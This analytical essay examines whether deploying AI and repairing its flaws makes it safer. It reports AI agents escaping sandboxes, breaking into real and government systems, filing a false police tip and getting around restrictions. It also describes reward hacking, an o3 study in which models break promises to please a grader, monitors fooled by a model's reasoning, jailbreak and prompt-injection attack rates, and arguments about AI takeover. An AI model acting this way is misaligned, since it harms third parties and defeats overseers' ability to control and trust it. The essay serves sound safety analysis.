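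Bans are less useful against prompt injection, because an attacker who plants instructions in an email doesn't need an account with the AI developer. The attacker can also send the same email to a thousand people, and each recipient's agent that reads it gives the attack another chance to work. The developer's best chance of catching the attack is to notice the same suspicious text in many inboxes. Users may not report it, because an agent can carry out the hidden instructions and still give a normal-looking answer.

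In practice, repeated attempts aren't independent. The security company Gray Swan found that 4.7% of single attempts with a strong prompt injection got past Claude Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 38% of the time in ten attempts and 99% of the time in 100. Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%. Some of the situations it tested were probably easy to attack and others nearly impossible, so extra attempts on the hard ones mostly failed again. Assuming independence can therefore overstate how often repeated attacks succeed, and developers have to measure that rate directly.

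### Jailbreaks now take experts longer to find

In May 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found four widely used chatbots highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*. The institute, now the AI Security Institute, has since measured how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, one that works for many different harmful requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. The experts took ten minutes to break the first and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to break the second.

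Unlike the OpenBSD and Debian studies, this comparison records search effort directly. It measures that effort in expert time, which is close to the price Schechter wanted to track.

The 40-fold rise probably overstates the general trend. It comes from two systems and covers only biological misuse, which developers defend against more heavily than almost anything else. The experts broke the first system with a jailbreak that was already public but had to invent one for the second, so part of the rise reflects the extra time it takes to invent a jailbreak. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, put the time needed for a jailbreak at about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. The institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

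More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The UK AI Security Institute concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into its defences. This gives some support to the argument that repair works, but it also means developers can't rely on their next model to be safer without that effort.

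Expert hours may soon be a poor measure of how hard a model is to jailbreak. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If computers can do most of the searching, an attack that used to take an expert a day could again take little human effort.

### Filters for whole categories of harm

Some of the improvement has come from filters that Anthropic calls constitutional classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains that Anthropic writes a "constitution" describing which kinds of content to allow and forbid, then uses it to generate many examples for training the filters. One filter checks what users send, and another checks the model's answer as it appears. When a new threat emerges, Anthropic can revise the constitution and generate new examples without waiting for users to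 report each dangerous prompt.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes an updated system that judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it, because an answer can look harmless on its own. It runs its most compute-intensive checks only on conversations that a lighter check has flagged. The aim was to provide strong protection with less computation and to reduce the main side effect of filters, which is blocking harmless conversations.

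Anthropic has also paid members of the public to look for jailbreaks. In *Claude Fable 5 Prompt Leak Is a User Manual for Long-Running Agents*, alphasignalai reports that the bounty programme had received about 100,000 attempts by 5 June 2026, shortly before the release of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic said its testing had found no universal jailbreaks, and it judged that breaking the model's cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

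If 100,000 independent attempts all failed, Miller's calculation would put the success rate below about 3 in 100,000. But the next attacker may be much more skilled than the average bounty hunter. People can also disagree about what counts as a success. Soon after Fable 5's release, a researcher claimed to have jailbroken it. Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information from public sources, according to SecurityWeek.

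In September, Anthropic reported that an outside company, Trajectory Labs, had spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. That is about ten times the seven hours the UK institute's experts needed to break one system, but the testers and the kind of misuse were different, so the two figures don't show a trend.

Trajectory Labs obtained working attack code in four sessions. In each, a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps, and most of what Fable 5.1 contributed was generic or educational material that Anthropic's policy allows. Changing Fable 5.1 to block this material for everyone would be a poor remedy, because it would also block a lot of legitimate work.

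### Learning from a few observed attacks

Developers can sometimes stop attacks they haven't seen by studying a few that they have. *Rapid Response* (Peng et al., 2024) tested this by generating many variations on each observed jailbreak and training a filter on them. The filter greatly reduced the success of similar jailbreaks and of ones that differed from its training examples, while refusing only modestly more harmless requests.

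This is probably the best evidence that iterative deployment can work against attackers, because the repair starts from attacks that someone has used. Its main weakness is that Peng and colleagues used a fixed collection of attacks, whereas a real attacker could test new jailbreaks against the updated filter and keep the ones that worked.

Training a model on more attacks doesn't necessarily make it harder to attack. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) described research in which agents became easier to hijack after training on more prompt injections. A collection of thousands of successful attacks may be mostly variations on a few ideas. A developer who trains on all of them then learns about only those few ideas, and may teach the model to watch for the wording the attacks share. Duplicate bug reports raised the same problem in 2026 for counting flaws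 in software.

### Prompt injection rates depend on the attacker

Published success rates for prompt injection have fallen sharply. In February 2026, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a computer through its screen, according to VentureBeat. Within 200 tries, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. In Anthropic's September test of the same kind of task, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 2 of 2,800 tries, each in a different one of the 14 scenarios. The two tests may not have been identical, but the difference in results is very large.

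Results from public competitions also look good. Gray Swan built a test from 1,804 attacks that had been submitted in its competitions and had worked on several models. The test gave attackers up to 15 tries in each of 37 scenarios. They succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, 9.2% against the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% against most of the others. But Anthropic reports results only for models that contestants had not been attacking, because attacks work better on the model they were designed for. The 1.0% therefore measures how well Fable 5.1 resists attacks designed for other models.

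New attacks can also make an unchanged model look worse. In July, attackers given 15 tries succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By September, the test had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the figure was 4.8%. Anthropic had also changed which safeguards were active during the test, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

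The clearest demonstration comes from coding. In February, VentureBeat reported that all 200 attacks on Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment had failed. Gray Swan later trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 tries at each. It then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic published both sets of results. The filters in the last two columns look for hidden instructions in what an agent reads.

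| Model | Earlier attacker, success per try | Stronger attacker, success per try | Stronger attacker, with filters | Scenarios in which it succeeded despite the filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% | 39 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% | 35 of 40 |

The first two columns of results differ only in the attacker. Opus 5 looked much safer than Fable 5.1 against the weaker attacker and much worse against the stronger one. The filters cut the stronger attacker's success rate per try against Fable 5.1 by more than three-quarters, but with 200 tries it still succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic regards the test as much harsher than real life, where attackers rarely know the exact task in advance and risk detection with each try. That is a fair point about the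 absolute numbers, but it doesn't explain why the same models did much worse against the stronger attacker.

The test also gave evidence that a safeguard against misuse of the model had made it easier for attackers to hijack other people's agents. When Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. All of the stronger attacker's successes came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a successful attack. However, the filter didn't assign requests at random, so the ones Fable 5.1 answered may have been harder to exploit.

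The most impressive result came from browser agents, where none of 1,100 attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded against Anthropic's strongest safeguards. But those attacks were developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, and had not been adapted to Fable 5.1 or its safeguards. A 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues, which Anthropic cites, showed that many published defences failed once attackers adapted to them. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions but 97.13% of attempts hidden in outside material, which means the hidden attempts worked nearly 300 times as often.

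### Using up attacks or raising their price

The evidence suggests that patches make successful attacks harder to find but don't use up the supply. Attacks that once took minutes now take hours against the best-defended systems, and an unchanged attacker succeeds less often against some newer models. The supply does not appear to be running out, because in Gray Swan's results stronger attackers still found many attacks that weaker ones had missed, much as better AI models kept finding new flaws in Firefox and Linux.

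An attacker's cost per harmful answer depends on the cost of finding a jailbreak and on how many times it works before the developer blocks it. Suppose an expert's time costs $100 an hour. A jailbreak that takes ten minutes to find and works 1,000 times costs less than two cents per answer. One that takes seven hours to find and works as many times costs 70 cents per answer, which would deter almost nobody. If the developer blocks it after ten uses, the cost rises to $70 per answer.

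A developer that can't prevent jailbreaks can still make them much less useful by catching them quickly, which requires monitoring real use. Quick detection doesn't help if the first successful answer does the damage, or if the attacker is a government willing to spend $100,000. It also fails for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Attackers can try as often as they like on their own computers, remove the filters, and keep using a jailbreak indefinitely because the developer can't patch their copies. Davies reported that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break.

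The UK AI Security Institute argues that making attacks harder can at least give society time to prepare. The cost of building a model with a given ability tends to fall quickly, so dangerous abilities eventually spread to models with weak safeguards. Strong safeguards on the leading models delay the point at which misuse becomes easy.

### Limiting what a fooled model can do

If a company's agent reads the email with the hidden request and forwards a month of messages, the developer could block that exact sentence in minutes, but the attacker could reword it just as quickly.

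A filter that looks for any hidden instruction would cover a whole family of attacks, and this can work well. In Anthropic's tests of browser agents, an attacker that adapted over 100 tries per scenario had a success rate against Opus 4.5 of 8.0% without safeguards, 7.6% with the original ones and 1.4% with improved ones. Anthropic made the improvements after it released a preview of its browser extension. The improved safeguards also cut the success rate against an older model, Sonnet 4, from 13.8% to 2.0%. But such a filter is itself a trained model, so an attacker can search for something it misses.

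The developer could instead limit what the agent can do. If the agent needs the user's approval to send messages to a new address, it can't send them there without that approval, even if the hidden text fools it completely. Anthropic's strongest safeguards go partway towards this by adding a second filter that checks the agent's actions before they take effect. An attack then has to get past both filters, but the second is still a trained model and gives a weaker guarantee than a fixed rule. However, a fixed rule also requires users to approve ordinary messages to new contacts, and some will start approving everything without reading it.

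This kind of design offers less protection against jailbreaks that ask for dangerous information. No later step can stop the harm once the user has read the answer, so the equivalent protection is a model that never learned the information. O'Brien and colleagues took a step toward this by filtering training data, but the UK AI Security Institute considers it unclear how well such filtering would work in practice.

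## Failures that appear only in more capable models

An agent can act against its user's wishes even when nobody has tricked it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their agents had got around restrictions to finish their tasks, in ways the companies had not caught in testing. These cases challenge premise 5, that the system changes slowly enough for repairs to reduce the number of flaws.

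### Flaws added and flaws removed

The number of flaws in a system falls from one release to the next only if the developer removes more flaws than they add. In ordinary software, new flaws come mostly from new code, but in an AI system they can also come from a new model, tool, permission or use.

A new permission can make a harmless tendency dangerous. A model that keeps trying other addresses when a web page won't load does no damage if it can only read a few approved sites. If the developer gives it a company password, the same tendency could lead it to open private files, even though its weights haven't changed.

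Suppose a system starts with 100 flaws, and the developer fixes half the existing flaws between releases. If each release adds 30 new flaws, the total falls to 80, then 70, and eventually settles at 60. But if that number grows by 25% with each release after the first, because each model can do more, the total falls to 80 and then 78, which looks like progress. It then rises to 86 and 101, even though the developer still fixes half the flaws each time.

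Anthropic trains its models partly on reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. Some have defects that let a model earn a high score without doing the task, which is known as reward hacking. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 Anthropic had been producing environments faster than it could vet them, and defects had started to outpace its ability to filter or fix them. In April it froze all changes to the environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of those in use and reinstated them only after repairs. Some defective environments still got through, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

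Such defects can affect a model's behaviour in situations very different from the training task. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that were open to reward hacking. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox, the sealed-off space where it was supposed to work, and attacked other systems. Its behaviour had been much better before this training.

### OpenAI pauses a long-running model

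Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI had designed the model to work on its own for very long periods. When staff used it for other work, it sometimes bypassed technical restrictions and instructions that would have kept it from finishing a task. Earlier models had usually stopped at such barriers.

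OpenAI had tested the model before allowing this use, but its tests suited shorter tasks. Many of its controls also checked only one action at a time, so they could miss a series of steps that each look acceptable but together amount to something nobody would approve.

OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It had found that its models became worse at retaining instructions during long tasks, so it trained this model to retain them better. It also built a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause it and alert the user, who decides whether the model should continue. The company gave users better tools for inspecting what the model had done, then restored limited access.

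Before doing so, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. It didn't publish the number of cases or the share caught. The replays didn't exactly reproduce the original situations, and the model didn't always try the same thing again. The test also covered only failures OpenAI already knew about.

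OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it began restoring access. This is encouraging, but the period is short. If serious incidents had been happening once every two weeks on average, there would be a 14% chance of seeing none in four weeks even if the safeguards did nothing. Restricting access would make a month without incidents even more likely.

Past deployment seems to have prepared OpenAI better to respond to this failure than to predict it. The company already had monitoring and the means to stop the model, and both worked. Its existing tests, which should have reflected what it learned from earlier models, did not reveal the failure beforehand. The company discovered it through limited internal use, not a public release.

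Its agents had also worked together to break into websites in search of information, including some run by the Australian government, according to *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of TechCrunch's reporting. In October OpenAI decided to stop giving frontier models internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). These incidents may have involved other models or happened before the July repairs, so the repairs may not have failed. But fixing one long-running model hadn't made the company confident about its other models.

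### Anthropic's delay in finding failures

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude models exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form or got around limits on data access. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

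Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, it sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited several actions, including creating accounts and making purchases, but not submitting forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on for investigation.

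A new job, access to live websites and a gap in the instructions were enough to cause this failure. It didn't depend on a jump in capability, since Haiku 4.5 was a small model from an earlier generation. A developer that counts only new models as changes to the system would overlook additions like these.

The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic had found the problems during a review that began in July. It suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

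In September Anthropic reported four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. An early version of Opus 4.6 was involved in one incident in January, which Anthropic discovered only in August. By then three other models had also attacked real systems in exercises built by the same outside partner. If someone had noticed the January incident at once, Anthropic could probably have prevented the others by closing the connection.

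Anthropic had already described milder forms of the two main problems in earlier system cards: biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that it should stop, and recklessness in pursuing a task. But its testing before release had not shown that either could be this severe. None of its tests had combined mixed evidence about whether the systems were real with an exercise that had no permitted solution.

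Such failures can be extremely rare in one setting and common in another. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. At that rate, 1,000 similar tests would have a 4% chance of revealing the problem. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on, the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The cybersecurity safeguards used in Anthropic's general releases were off in both settings.

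### The same tests on eight models

After the incidents, Anthropic built two simulations to compare its models. The first was a cybersecurity exercise that models could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted the runs in which the model did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software or breaking into another organisation's system. In the second, Anthropic gave models ordinary coding tasks that they couldn't finish without testing or breaking the limits of their sandbox.

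| Model | Severely harmful action in the cybersecurity exercise | Attempted sandbox escape during coding work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Among the four Opus models, attempted escapes fell with every version, from 56% to 15%. But the rate of severely harmful actions in the exercise was higher for Opus 5 (31%) than for Opus 4.6 (21%). Someone who tracked only escapes would have had no reason to expect the 82% for Mythos 5. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did far better on both tests.

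The absolute rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might behave better in a real environment, though Mythos 5 had called the real internet a simulation.

A separate test scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, with lower scores better. Older models averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9. Mythos Preview averaged 2.4, but Mythos 5 did worse, at about 4. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 then averaged about 1.7 and 1.6. The test probably exaggerates the improvement because, like OpenAI's mental health tests, it used scenarios that existing models handled badly.

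This improvement is weak evidence that discovering failures through use helps developers fix them, because Anthropic hadn't been tracking biased reasoning closely before it investigated the incidents. It suspects that other changes to training caused the improvement. In an experiment, adding more training environments designed to teach good behaviour reduced biased reasoning. General improvements to training can therefore remove flaws that nobody has reported, but developers who don't know why a flaw went away can't be sure it won't return.

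### What developers carry into the next model

The best argument for carry-over is that developers learn from an incident which conditions to test. A failure that happens once in 23,500 runs is very hard to find by chance, but after Anthropic knew the conditions, it could reproduce similar behaviour in most runs of Mythos 5. It now includes these scenarios in its standard testing before release. It has also built a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a sandbox, and it reports that the monitor reliably catches the behaviour seen in the incidents.

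Staff also accumulate experience. Anthropic noticed reward hacking in Claude Sonnet 3.7 only late in training, and it has been building tools to detect the problem since then. In February 2026, it spotted signs of reward hacking in Mythos Preview early enough to discard three days of training and resume from an earlier version.

Companies can also learn from each other's incidents. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sandbox, Anthropic began the search that uncovered its own first three incidents. Anthropic later recreated part of OpenAI's incident in a simulation. None of its production models carried out the attack, but a model it had trained to reward hack carried it out in 38% of runs.

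But a model that persists through longer tasks has to be more reliable at each step. Suppose a model takes a harmful action once in every 100,000 steps, independently of its earlier steps. A task of 20 steps has a 0.02% chance of including a harmful action, while a task of 2,000 steps has about a 2% chance. To keep the risk per task unchanged, the developer would have to make each step 100 times safer. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions in its most serious incident, about as many as in the longer task.

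In practice the steps aren't independent, and long tasks can create problems of their own. Anthropic replayed that incident with a reminder about which systems Mythos 5 was allowed to touch. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since then. OpenAI's models had the same weakness, which a test of single questions and answers would miss.

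Existing monitors may not work on the next model either. One of Anthropic's monitors would have caught the incidents involving Opus 4.7 and an internal research model, but it flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident. The model's written reasoning had led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

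Failures can also do more harm when models can act. A chatbot with biased reasoning might give someone a bad argument, but Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used a leaked credential to enter a security company's live database. Anthropic thinks all 15 systems were security scanners that installed the software to inspect it, which would have limited the harm.

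Fixing a known failure can leave related ones in place. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports Anthropic's claim that it has eliminated the blackmail earlier Claude models used in tests with fictional scenarios. In a follow-up to its original tests, Anthropic described agents altering records, hiding a change to code and mislabelling a transcript. Some of these may be old flaws that nobody had looked for, so finding them doesn't prove that newer models have more flaws overall.

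Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites the company's experience with earlier models as evidence that current models are unlikely to have severe, widespread misalignment that has gone unnoticed. It also lists as a limitation that models' capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger.

Lessons from deployment seem to carry over well to failures whose conditions developers can recreate, but they are much less useful for predicting how a model will behave when given a longer task or a new permission. When repairs fell behind in 2026, Anthropic froze its training environments, and both companies cut some of their models off from the internet. Anthropic also cited the difficulty of predicting real behaviour from tests as a reason to support coordinated limits on the pace of frontier AI development, which would give safety research more time to catch up.

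## Failures that are hidden or cannot be undone

OpenAI was able to repair its long-running model in July 2026 because staff saw it getting around restrictions. Some failures go unseen, so using the system never reveals the flaws behind them, contrary to premise 2. Others could do so much damage that nobody would be able to apply the lesson.

### What feedback leaves behind

Suppose the pharmacy chatbot has 100 equally harmful flaws. Customers notice the failures that 90 of them cause, such as rude replies and orders for the wrong product. The other ten lead to slightly wrong advice, and customers who feel worse a week later blame the illness they already had. The developer uses the complaints to remove 90% of the visible flaws.

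| | Visible flaws | Hidden flaws | Fall in observed failures | Fall in true failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90 | 10 | – | – |
| After one round of repair | 9 | 10 | 90% | 81% |
| After two rounds | 0.9 | 10 | 99% | 89% |
| After one round, if a third of the repairs only hide the flaw | 9 | 37 | 90% | 54% |

One round of repair makes customers much safer, but ten of the 19 remaining flaws are hidden. Further rounds help little, because repairs based on complaints can't remove the ten flaws that nobody complains about. In the last row, 27 of the 81 corrected flaws keep doing the same harm in a form that customers don't notice. Complaints still fall by 90%, so the developer can't tell from them whether it has removed the flaws or hidden some.

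In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth (2022) explains how repairs can hide flaws. In his example, a software executive pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. They could earn the money by fixing errors, but it's easier to stop the program from reporting them. Even if nobody plans this, silent failures will spread if the executive promotes the teams whose dashboards show the fewest errors.

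Wentworth thinks the same thing happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A rater who misses an error may score the wrong answer as highly as a correct one, so training doesn't remove the error. If an error makes the answer more pleasing, training can make the error more common, as probably happened with GPT-4o's sycophancy.

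Wentworth calls the method "uniquely terrible" for this reason. That seems too harsh, because raters catch many errors, and removing 81 flaws helps a lot even if ten stay hidden. The method's harm depends on how often raters miss errors.

### A model that follows its grader

A model might also behave well only because it expects the automatic grader in its training to reward good behaviour. Such a model will act the same as one that does what its developers want whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell the two apart.

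Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and users preferred single ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then tends to use the quotation marks its documents said the grader prefers, the model is following the grader's preference rather than the users'. The researchers used training documents instead of stating the preferences in a prompt because a capable model might recognise the test and change its behaviour.

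They repeated this for four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive stages of a training run that included no safety training, and averaged the results over 14 sets of coding tasks. Later versions sided more with the grader, whether the documents described a conflict between the grader and users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When the conflict was between two of those other parties, the results changed much less between versions.

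Another experiment tested honesty by making the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then either break the promise or leave its task unfinished. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents said that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
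|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Someone who tested only the copies in the last column would have seen promise-breaking fall from 24% to 9% and might have concluded that training was making the model more honest. The rise from 40% to 87% in the other column probably exaggerates the change, because reading about honesty had made both early copies break fewer promises than usual. The gap between the two copies is a better measure, and it grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a test that tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports.

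A developer who discovers a failure can add similar cases to the training data, but this repair may be less reliable if the model correctly predicts what the grader will reward. Such a model will score well on the added cases, so training has nothing to correct, even though the model may still behave badly where it expects no grader or a careless one.

The method seems to measure a real tendency. The researchers also applied it to two models that another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained in a way that taught them to cheat on coding tests. On short programming tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. But the evidence that this tendency grows during normal training comes from a single run and mostly short tasks, and the increase was small or uncertain on two of the four main task sets.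 Safety training might also have changed the result, so the study can't show how common the problem is in released products.

Monitoring what agents do can catch some failures that graders miss. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, UK AI Security Institute, December 2026).

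### When nobody knows what to look for

Wentworth's main argument is about where people who want to prevent human extinction should put their effort:

1. In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it, and this works well.
2. If people can deal with the dangers of AI in this way, humanity will probably survive.
3. So if AI does kill everyone, it will probably be because this process broke down.
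4. Work to prevent extinction should therefore concentrate on the ways it could break down.

None of this implies that trial and error usually fails. The argument's weak point is its assumption that people will fix the problems they can see. Software developers left most of the vulnerabilities reported to them in bulk unfixed, and an AI company might leave a known danger in place because fixing it would let a competitor get ahead. So some of the risk remains even where feedback works. Trial and error can also break down only partly, because researchers can sometimes make a hidden problem visible, as Højmark and colleagues did.

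The process can break down if nobody asks the right question. Wentworth imagines asking an AI for a cheap fusion generator to power a house. The design works perfectly, and the owner shares it online without asking whether someone could turn it into a bomb. Testing how well it generates power wouldn't reveal the danger. Wide use eventually would, but by then anyone could have the plans.

People could ask an AI what they have overlooked, but they would need a way to check its answer. Wentworth compares them to a medieval lord who watches an enemy make gunpowder but doesn't know what it is. If one adviser says the powder will explode and another says it lets people see distant places, the lord doesn't know enough to tell which adviser is right.

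AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that in almost every field it is much easier to check an idea than to come up with it. He is probably right about most engineering. A computer can check a formal proof in minutes, and a pilot plant can show whether a new process works. But no quick test can establish how a new chemical will affect children over 20 years.

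### Harms that no single user can report

Wentworth's historical example is leaded petrol. It made engines run more smoothly, but its damage to people's minds took decades to become clear. No laboratory trial would have exposed the problem, because a test would have had to run for decades on a large scale, as public use of the fuel in effect did.

An AI system could cause a similar harm that no user would be able to report. Suppose regular use of a chatbot raised a person's yearly risk of some illness from 1% to 1.1%. Among 100 million users, that would cause 100,000 extra cases a year. But 10 of every 11 users who became ill would have become ill anyway, so no individual user could tell whether the chatbot was responsible.

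To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need to follow about 163,000 users and as many similar non-users for a year. A popular service has enough users, but someone would first have to suspect a link between chatbots and the illness. If nearly everyone used chatbots, researchers would also struggle to find a comparison group. If the illness took ten years to appear, the developer would have replaced the model many times before anyone saw the result.

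A harm can also build up without any single conversation going wrong. OpenAI's 2025 statement on safety lists "societal disruption" as a kind of failure, alongside misuse and misaligned AI. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the statement describes this danger too narrowly. Companies and governments might hand one decision after another to AI because it does each job more efficiently, until people have lost overall control. No one would have misused the AI, and it might have done exactly what they asked. A developer could then report a failure rate of zero per conversation while the harm grew.

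Trial and error can make the problem of hidden failures worse if people aim for the wrong measure. In a passage that Wentworth quotes, Christiano gives the example of police who want fewer complaints about crime. They can prevent crimes or suppress the complaints, and anyone who looks only at the number of complaints will count both as success.

Leaded petrol shows that ordinary testing can miss slow, widespread harms, but it is weak evidence about how likely AI is to cause one. The best defence is probably to measure people's health, skills and control over decisions directly, without waiting for complaints.

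### The first critical try

Lead did enormous damage, but people survived it and changed the fuel. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in 2022 that people would not get this chance with a sufficiently powerful AI. His argument has five main steps:

1. An AI much more capable than people, with the wrong goals, would kill everyone.
2. Nobody could learn from that failure, so the first attempt to run an AI at that level has to succeed. Yudkowsky calls this the first critical try.
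3. Developers therefore have to learn how to make such an AI safe from weaker systems, whose failures people can survive.
4. Some of the most dangerous problems won't appear in weaker systems, or will return after a patch that seemed to work.
5. A careful developer can't solve the problem by stopping, because within a couple of years others will be able to build the same thing.

He concluded that disaster was close to certain on the current path, but expected that researchers could solve the problem if they had a century and could retry as often as they liked.

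Reliability mathematics supports the argument that developers must succeed early when failure is irreversible. In the simple growth models, a developer removes a flaw only after it has caused a failure. For the railway ticket machine, that failure means giving away one ticket. The system with ten common flaws and 1,000 rare ones would fail 1,010 times before all its flaws were removed. If one of those failures would kill everyone, somebody has to find that flaw without waiting for it to cause a failure.

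The total risk also depends on how quickly developers learn. If each new model had a 1% chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe, the risk over ten models would be 9.6%. If lessons from each model halved the risk of the next, the total would be about 2%, with half of it coming from the first model. But if each model were 25% riskier than the one before because it was more capable, the total would be about 29%. In this last case, a developer could be learning a lot, but not fast enough to offset the risk from greater capability.

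The most disputed step is the claim that weaker systems won't reveal the important problems. Yudkowsky's main reason is that an AI can't realistically overpower people until it is very capable. A weaker AI might therefore behave well in every test, and a stronger one might deliberately do the same until it could overpower people. The o3 experiment shows that a model's good behaviour can depend on what it expects a grader to reward, but it provides no evidence that the model was waiting for an opportunity.

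Engineers sometimes succeed without being able to test a system in the conditions where it must work. *a non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies* gives the example of space probes, and argues that their designers rely on strong theories that AI researchers lack. This partly answers Patel, who could not think of a field that had made its products safer mostly by thinking. But space engineers have also learned from probes they lost, which is possible only when the loss is survivable.

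### Whether smaller failures would give warning

Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that the first critical try has to succeed, but thought developers could learn a lot beforehand. They can build small models that show a particular failure, then test remedies on them. Christiano also expected weaker forms of each dangerous ability to appear first. Developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, which would make it harder for a system to hide what it could do.

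Christiano also saw no reason to expect a drastic leap from weak systems to strong ones, because developers can keep training a system as its abilities grow. Repairs would then have to keep working through many small changes, and developers could correct them along the way. Researchers could even study deception early, and if they learned to prevent it, they could then find the problems it might have concealed.

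Anthropic's experience in 2026 partly supports both sides. Before the break-ins, the company had seen its agents act recklessly in milder ways, but it had not predicted how severe the recklessness could become.

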